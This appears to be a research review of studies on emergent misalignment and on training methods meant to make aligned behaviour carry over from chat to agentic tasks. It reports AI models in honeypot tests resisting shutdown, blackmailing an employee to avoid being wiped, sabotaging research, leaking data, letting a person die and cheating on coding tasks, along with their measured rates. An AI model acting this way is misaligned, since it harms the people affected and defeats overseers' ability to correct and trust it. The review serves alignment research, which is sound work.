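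Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocked a small set of activation directions throughout the fine-tuning of one 14-billion-parameter model. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the same directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so its effect was not limited to the broader misalignment.

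Other researchers emphasise what the model loses. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features became less active in misaligned models, and that strengthening them again could restore good behaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that good behaviour in many subjects depends on the same few directions, so damaging them in one subject affects behaviour in all. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning may also weaken the model's ability to keep different characters apart. These accounts can all be true. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's activations before the harmful fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would get bad answers afterwards. This also suggests that much depends on the model as it was before that training.

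Good behaviour can spread too, so the asymmetry may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. SFT on 120 examples of secure code brought its measured misalignment back to 0%, including on questions unrelated to programming. Those examples probably restored behaviour that GPT-4o had learned earlier, which is easier than teaching new behaviour.

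Such quick recoveries can also be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a difference in length between the good and bad responses accounted for much of the apparent, almost immediate recovery from misalignment after a few good examples. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

Bad examples don't always have a lasting effect either. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about AI systems behaving badly, before its reasoning training. The documents made it less aligned in situations like those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the reasoning training. On more realistic chat and agent tests, it scored about the same as a model trained on documents about AI systems behaving well.

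### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

RL can produce the same failures. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers in one subject, it also became misaligned in others. With RL, unlike SFT, the effect was stronger in a version without safety training. Wang and colleagues suggest the starting model matters more in RL because it generates the responses it is trained on.

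Good behaviour learned through RLHF can also fail to carry over from chat to agentic tasks. At Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had become misaligned after learning to cheat on programming tasks during RL. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) report in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that standard RLHF made the model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic ones. Claude 4's safety training, which was mostly chat, had left a similar gap. Replacing SFT with RLHF therefore doesn't solve the problem if the training covers only conversations.

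Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young explain that the step from chat to tools is so large because chat training covers little of what an agent faces. In a chat test, the tester might tell the model that a company will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent might have to infer that it will be replaced from one email among others about lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and nobody would ask it a moral question. The agent also acts through many small steps that may each look harmless, and the software around the model adds memory and prompts it to plan.

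Training the model as an agent would make the training examples more like its actual use, but outside developers can put it into software its maker never tested. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young therefore expect good behaviour learned in one agent setup to fail in some others. They call the evidence preliminary and say it is still unclear how large the gap between chat and agentic behaviour usually is.

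## What must demonstrations contain for aligned behaviour to carry over?

Anthropic first tried to reduce the blackmail seen in tests of Claude 4 by adding demonstrations of good behaviour in similar situations, but this helped surprisingly little. Kutasov and colleagues then got much better results by changing what the demonstrations contained. They argue that a model has to learn why good behaviour is good, as well as seeing examples of it. Other teams have tested related ideas, with results ranging from near-complete success to no measurable effect.

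### Declining the same temptation

The tests are honeypots, invented situations that offer a model a tempting way to misbehave. In one, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the messages that the company is about to wipe it and the employee in charge is having an affair. It could protect itself by threatening to expose him. In the other two tests, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers averaged the rate of misbehaviour over all three.

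Claude Sonnet 4 gave in to the temptations in the tests 22% of the time on average. Anthropic had Claude invent tens of thousands of situations with the same structure, sampled responses to them, and used a language model to remove every response in which the assistant gave in. SFT on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%, although all of them showed an assistant declining a temptation much like those in the tests. Selecting responses with Anthropic's RLHF preference model worked even less well.

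The researchers next added instructions to Claude's system prompt when sampling the responses, then deleted the instructions before training. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The assistant still resisted the temptation, but it discussed the ethics of the situation more.

| SFT data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
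|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Declining them and giving ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Two of the published excerpts show the difference. In one, sampled without extra instructions, the assistant assesses damage to fishing boats, and staff emails suggest sabotaging a rival system. The assistant writes mostly about its goals and the rival's failures before saying it will not sabotage the system. In the other, sampled with the instructions, an assistant could alter performance data. It explains that this would falsify records, says the criteria for judging it are flawed, and plans to raise the problem through proper channels.

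This probably mattered partly because SFT trains on every token of a response, so the fishing-boat example mostly teaches the model to write about its goals and its rival. Filtering by the final action leaves all that text in place. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a similar problem with adversarial tool-use transcripts. After SFT on them, Llama 3.3 70B leaked information in about 24% of runs of one honeypot, up from 4.6%, and filtering the dataset made no meaningful difference. The damage was narrow, however, since blackmail stayed below 3%.

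### Advice to someone else in a dilemma

Training on near-copies of a test can reduce misbehaviour on that test without improving behaviour elsewhere. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues therefore looked for training data that did not resemble the tests. In their "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to disrupt without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, because people who know the grid need to make that decision, and suggests ways to speed up human approval.

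Training on three million tokens of such advice worked as well on the honeypots as training on 85 million tokens of test-like data. The model trained on the advice also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. That makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to recognise the honeypots.

The last step in producing the advice was essential. Claude first wrote each response under a system prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution, Anthropic's written principles for the model. Another instance of Claude then read the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without this rewriting, the model misbehaved in 19% of runs, almost as often as before training. When the researchers instead left out a similar step that improved the users' questions,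 the model misbehaved in 2% of runs, which was within the margin of error.

This comparison shows that the quality of the responses matters a lot, but it does not isolate the effect of giving reasons. Rewriting may also have changed the tone, the advice or how strongly the responses supported human oversight. A cleaner test would remove only the explanation.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) comes closer to such a test, using Qwen models with 4 billion parameters. It compares SFT on examples of a behaviour with SFT on the reason for it, and reports that training with the reason generalises better. The behaviours were putting the final answer in a box, showing concern for animals and resisting shutdown. Reasons can therefore also help a bad behaviour generalise, as in the case of resisting shutdown.

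In Anthropic's datasets, the reasons were part of the reply visible to the user, and the model's extended thinking was switched off. Most of these experiments used SFT because it is quicker to try. Kutasov and colleagues say that the same prompts had similar effects in RL when the rewards favoured aligned responses, so the benefit does not depend on SFT.

### Did the training lack tools or judgement?

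The researchers considered three explanations for Claude 4's blackmail:

- Safety training had accidentally encouraged it.
- Other training, such as training for new abilities, had generalised badly.
- Safety training had left a gap, and in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They think the gap was largely responsible, because almost all the safety data was chat without tool use. In the experiments they describe, further RL reduced misbehaviour, which would be odd if RL had caused it. Another clue is that Claude Sonnet 4, in a test where it could sabotage cancer research, did so more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and wrote what an AI character would do in it.

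The lack of tool use in the older chat data cannot have been the whole problem, because the advice data was also chat and still removed nearly all of the misbehaviour in tests with tools. The older data may also have contained too few cases in which someone has to weigh a legitimate goal against honesty or human oversight.

In another experiment, the researchers took ordinary RL conversations containing harmful requests, added tool descriptions, and made the system prompts longer and more varied. The model's behaviour in the honeypots improved faster, even though the tools were never useful for the task. The gain was small, and because the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, it is unclear which helped.

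All of these results come from a developer assessing its own models, and most of the experiments used Claude's Sonnet and Haiku models, not the larger Opus ones. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Claude might still act harmfully in situations their tests do not cover.

### Reading about the principles first

Anthropic also tried teaching the principles before any demonstrations. The researchers trained a base model on synthetic documents and stories based on the constitution, then ran SFT on a general set of chats. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The 65% is much higher than the 22% for Claude Sonnet 4 because it comes from a different model and covers only blackmail.

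None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. A story can describe why a character makes a decision, which is harder to do in a chat reply. The documents also taught the constitution's contents better than chats containing the same information. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they had not fully adopted the character they had read about.

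Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested what such documents add when the demonstrations stay the same. A model spec is a document describing how a model should behave. Midtraining here means training on documents between pretraining and SFT.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on identical conversations that expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One copy was first trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a belief in affordable products, and the other on documents that attributed them to a preference for American things. After SFT, the first copy favoured cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second gave more pro-American answers to questions about politics and culture. The demonstrations fitted both values, and the earlier documents influenced which one the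 model learned.

A stricter analysis found a weaker effect. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment with six models. The documents alone can make a model more pro-American, so the researchers checked whether documents and demonstrations together did more than the sum of their separate effects:

$$T_{\text{both}}-T_{\text{SFT only}}-T_{\text{documents only}}+T_{\text{neither}}>0$$

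Here *T* measures how strongly the model shows the value in new areas. Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the effect was 0.16 for American values, but for affordability it was −0.04, which could be due to chance. Baines and colleagues did not have all of the original data and trained each version only once, so their replication is approximate.

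### From documents to behaviour with tools

Li and colleagues also tested models as email agents that discover they may be replaced. Their model spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single-turn conversations with no tool use.

They compared their method with the SFT stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model on chains of thought about a written specification. Baines and colleagues later tested the released models. The table shows how often the models misbehaved.

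| Model and who measured it | Before | SFT with reasoning | Documents, then SFT with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Li and colleagues | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Baines and colleagues | 67% | 48% | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B, Li and colleagues | 54% | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, Baines and colleagues | 51% | 14% | 11% |

The result for Qwen2.5 is strong and held up in an independent check, but for Qwen3, SFT with reasoning achieved most of the reduction by itself. When Li and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations to as many as 80,000, SFT with reasoning brought Qwen3 close to zero with or without the documents. The documents therefore help most when demonstrations are scarce. With Qwen2.5, they reduced the number of demonstrations needed for similar performance by a factor of about 40.

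Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone worked nearly as well on this test. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes the same order of training for Gemini 3 Flash and reports that the chat demonstrations were effective at making the traits hold in situations unlike the training data.

### A model that writes its own dilemmas

Anthropic relied on Claude to write and revise its training data, and many other methods use a stronger model or carefully selected prompts. In *SIGMA* (2026), Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues at Apple and Johns Hopkins University asked whether a model could improve its own alignment using only a model spec and some general guidance on what to write about. They used Qwen 3.6-27B in every role.

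The model wrote pairs of dilemmas that differed in one important fact, such as whether someone had authorised an action. It also wrote a marking scheme for each dilemma. Other calls to the same model checked that the marking scheme was consistent with the spec and that the task was not too easy. The model revised tasks that failed these checks. This produced 14,274 single-turn prompts.

For SFT, the model answered each prompt 16 times with the spec in the prompt, then judged its own answers. The researchers kept the best answer that fully satisfied the spec, along with its chain of thought, and removed the spec from the prompt before training. For RL, the model answered without the spec, and its reward depended on both the marking scheme and the spec.

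Zhang and colleagues compared these methods with several others, including Constitutional AI, in which the model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and STAR-1, the safety dataset that helped a DeepSeek-trained model much more than Granite. The self-generated versions of deliberative alignment and Constitutional AI used simpler prompts that the same Qwen model had written without the spec.

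| Training | Misbehaviour as an email agent | Harmful tool-use requests carried out | Harmless tool-use tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 22.6 | 76.6 |
| STAR-1, SFT | 27.2 | 16.3 | 65.3 |
| Constitutional AI, SFT | 35.3 | 26.0 | 78.3 |
| Deliberative alignment, SFT | 11.6 | 15.5 | 71.8 |
| Deliberative alignment, RL | 25.1 | 16.4 | 74.8 |
| SIGMA, SFT | 3.8 | 14.8 | 76.7 |
| SIGMA, RL | 9.0 | 14.9 | 76.9 |

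The email figures are the percentage of runs in which the model chose blackmail, leaking or letting a person die, averaged over the three scenarios. The other two columns are average scores out of 100 for how far the model carried out the task.

Ordinary SFT on single-turn text greatly improved behaviour on multi-step tasks with tools. Deliberative alignment with SFT also reduced misbehaviour, to 11.6%, so most of the gain did not require SIGMA's more elaborate dilemmas. Behaviour on harmful requests improved much less, and the uncertainty ranges before and after training overlap slightly.

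The test setting was new to the model, but SIGMA's training data covered the same subject. In one of the three kinds of dilemma in that data, a model is tempted to protect its goals or avoid oversight, as the email agent is in the test. SIGMA's data is therefore closer to the test than Anthropic's advice data, in which the user had the dilemma.

SFT may have outperformed RL because the SFT model copied reasoning that it had produced while reading the spec, whereas the RL model had to find good responses without the spec and learn from their scores. The SFT model even quoted clauses of the spec from memory. The comparison shows that SFT can transfer well when its demonstrations contain this reasoning, but it does not show that SFT is generally better than RL.

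When the researchers switched off thinking during the test, misbehaviour rose from 3.8% to 38.4% in the SFT model and from 9.0% to 32.5% in the RL model. Both rates remained well below the original model's 84.0% without thinking. Training had therefore changed some of the models' immediate responses, but much of the improvement depended on reasoning through the dilemma first.

### Explained values or more detailed rules

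Kutasov and colleagues emphasise reasons, but detailed rules can also help. Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five rules. The first stated the rules briefly, the second explained the values behind them, and the third was about as long as the second but added more specific rules instead. Both longer specs led to less misbehaviour than the brief one.

The explanations did reduce how often a model misused a safety rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the brief spec, 12% with the more detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. A model might use a rule against harming a company to justify blackmailing an employee who threatens the company, unless it has also learned what the rule is meant to protect.

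Zhang and colleagues found little overall difference between a spec with explained values and one with detailed rules. A spec reduced to the titles of its principles worked less well. When they removed the principles about being helpful, the model misbehaved least, but its score on harmless tool-use tasks fell from 76.6 to 66.8. These results support giving a model more guidance than a short list of rules, but they do not show that the guidance must be moral reasons.

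Describing a behaviour is also a weak substitute for demonstrating it. Baines and colleagues invented a charter with seven clauses that could decide which crew gets a trading voyage. All seven appeared in the documents, but the SFT examples required only five. GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion parameters) followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. For Gemma 3 27B, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described these clauses without showing them in use.

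### Documents whose effect faded

The clearest negative result comes from OpenAI researchers, who used documents that had worked well in an earlier study. In that study, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems in difficult situations. Some models were trained on documents in which the AI behaved well, and others on documents in which it behaved badly.

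The test described a situation and offered two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. An ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Training on documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced this to 9%, while training on documents about badly behaved ones raised it to 51%. Tice and colleagues based the documents on the test questions, with about 2,800 documents for each question and each kind of behaviour. But the documents about well-behaved systems also helped on textbook questions for which the researchers had written no documents, reducing the rate from 40% to 6%.

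Much of this effect lasted through SFT and direct preference optimisation. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The models were too small for realistic tests with tools, and the researchers did not train them with RL.

OpenAI researchers addressed these omissions. They took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the good documents and another on a similar amount of the bad ones. They trained a third copy on neither. They then used SFT and RL to train all three on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

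The three models still ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. Both models trained on documents matched or beat the third model on the chat tests, and the model trained on bad documents did best on one test of concern for human well-being. The researchers suggest that training on text about alignment failures of either kind may make the subject more prominent to the model. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on tests with tools.

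### Why some methods carried over and others did not

A lack of reasons doesn't obviously explain OpenAI's result, because Tice and colleagues' documents included the AI's reasons for rejecting the other action. But those documents consisted of many separate scenarios, whereas Anthropic's documents and Li and colleagues' documents described a whole set of principles and how they fit together. OpenAI's researchers mention documents about a model's spec as something still to try.

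The lack of aligned demonstrations may matter more. OpenAI's experiment did not follow the documents with examples of the assistant acting on them. Li and colleagues got their large reductions only when they combined documents with demonstrations, and SIGMA relied directly on demonstrations or rewards. Anthropic's fall from 65% to 19% came from training on documents and then on general chats. This suggests that special demonstrations are not always necessary, but the chats came from Anthropic's own training data and may have included some examples of harmless behaviour.

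Later training also differed. Anthropic reports that the benefits of its documents lasted through RL on tasks designed to make the model harmless, whereas OpenAI's RL rewarded correct answers in mathematics and programming. The results are compatible if improvements last when later training supports them and fade when it concentrates on something else.

The studies also used different tests. Anthropic, Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues all reported their largest improvements on similar honeypots, in which a model can protect itself or its goals by doing something plainly wrong. OpenAI also ran a version of the blackmail test, and there the model trained on good documents behaved better than the one trained on bad documents. OpenAI's tests with tools included programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would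 prevent a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Part of the disagreement may therefore arise because the studies measured different kinds of misbehaviour.

The type of model probably matters too. Tice and colleagues and OpenAI used the same documents and questions, but the effect was smaller in the larger reasoning model. The documents therefore can't explain the difference, but the models differed in size, reasoning and later training, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered. No study has yet trained the same model on each kind of document and then varied the later training and the tests.

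Baines and colleagues varied the later training in their invented trading world. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow the charter, and another described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. Both rules gave the same answer in every SFT example. When the rules later disagreed, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time after training on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after training on the cheapest-crew documents.

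This preference was fragile. When the researchers replaced 2% of the SFT examples (164 of 8,192) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model that had read about the charter followed it only 13% of the time. Li and colleagues' method held up better in a similar test. When Baines and colleagues reversed 2% of the demonstrations for Qwen2.5-32B, misbehaviour still rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model that had not read the documents.

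Using RL instead of SFT weakened the documents' influence too. The documents about the charter raised the rate at which a Gemma 4 model followed it by 34 points after SFT on the ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after RL without thinking. When the researchers let the model think during RL, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

In chat tests, the GLM model whose training included the 2% of profit-seeking examples still described and endorsed the charter about as often as the model that followed it. Only asking the two models about their principles would therefore have given a developer little reason to expect them to act differently.
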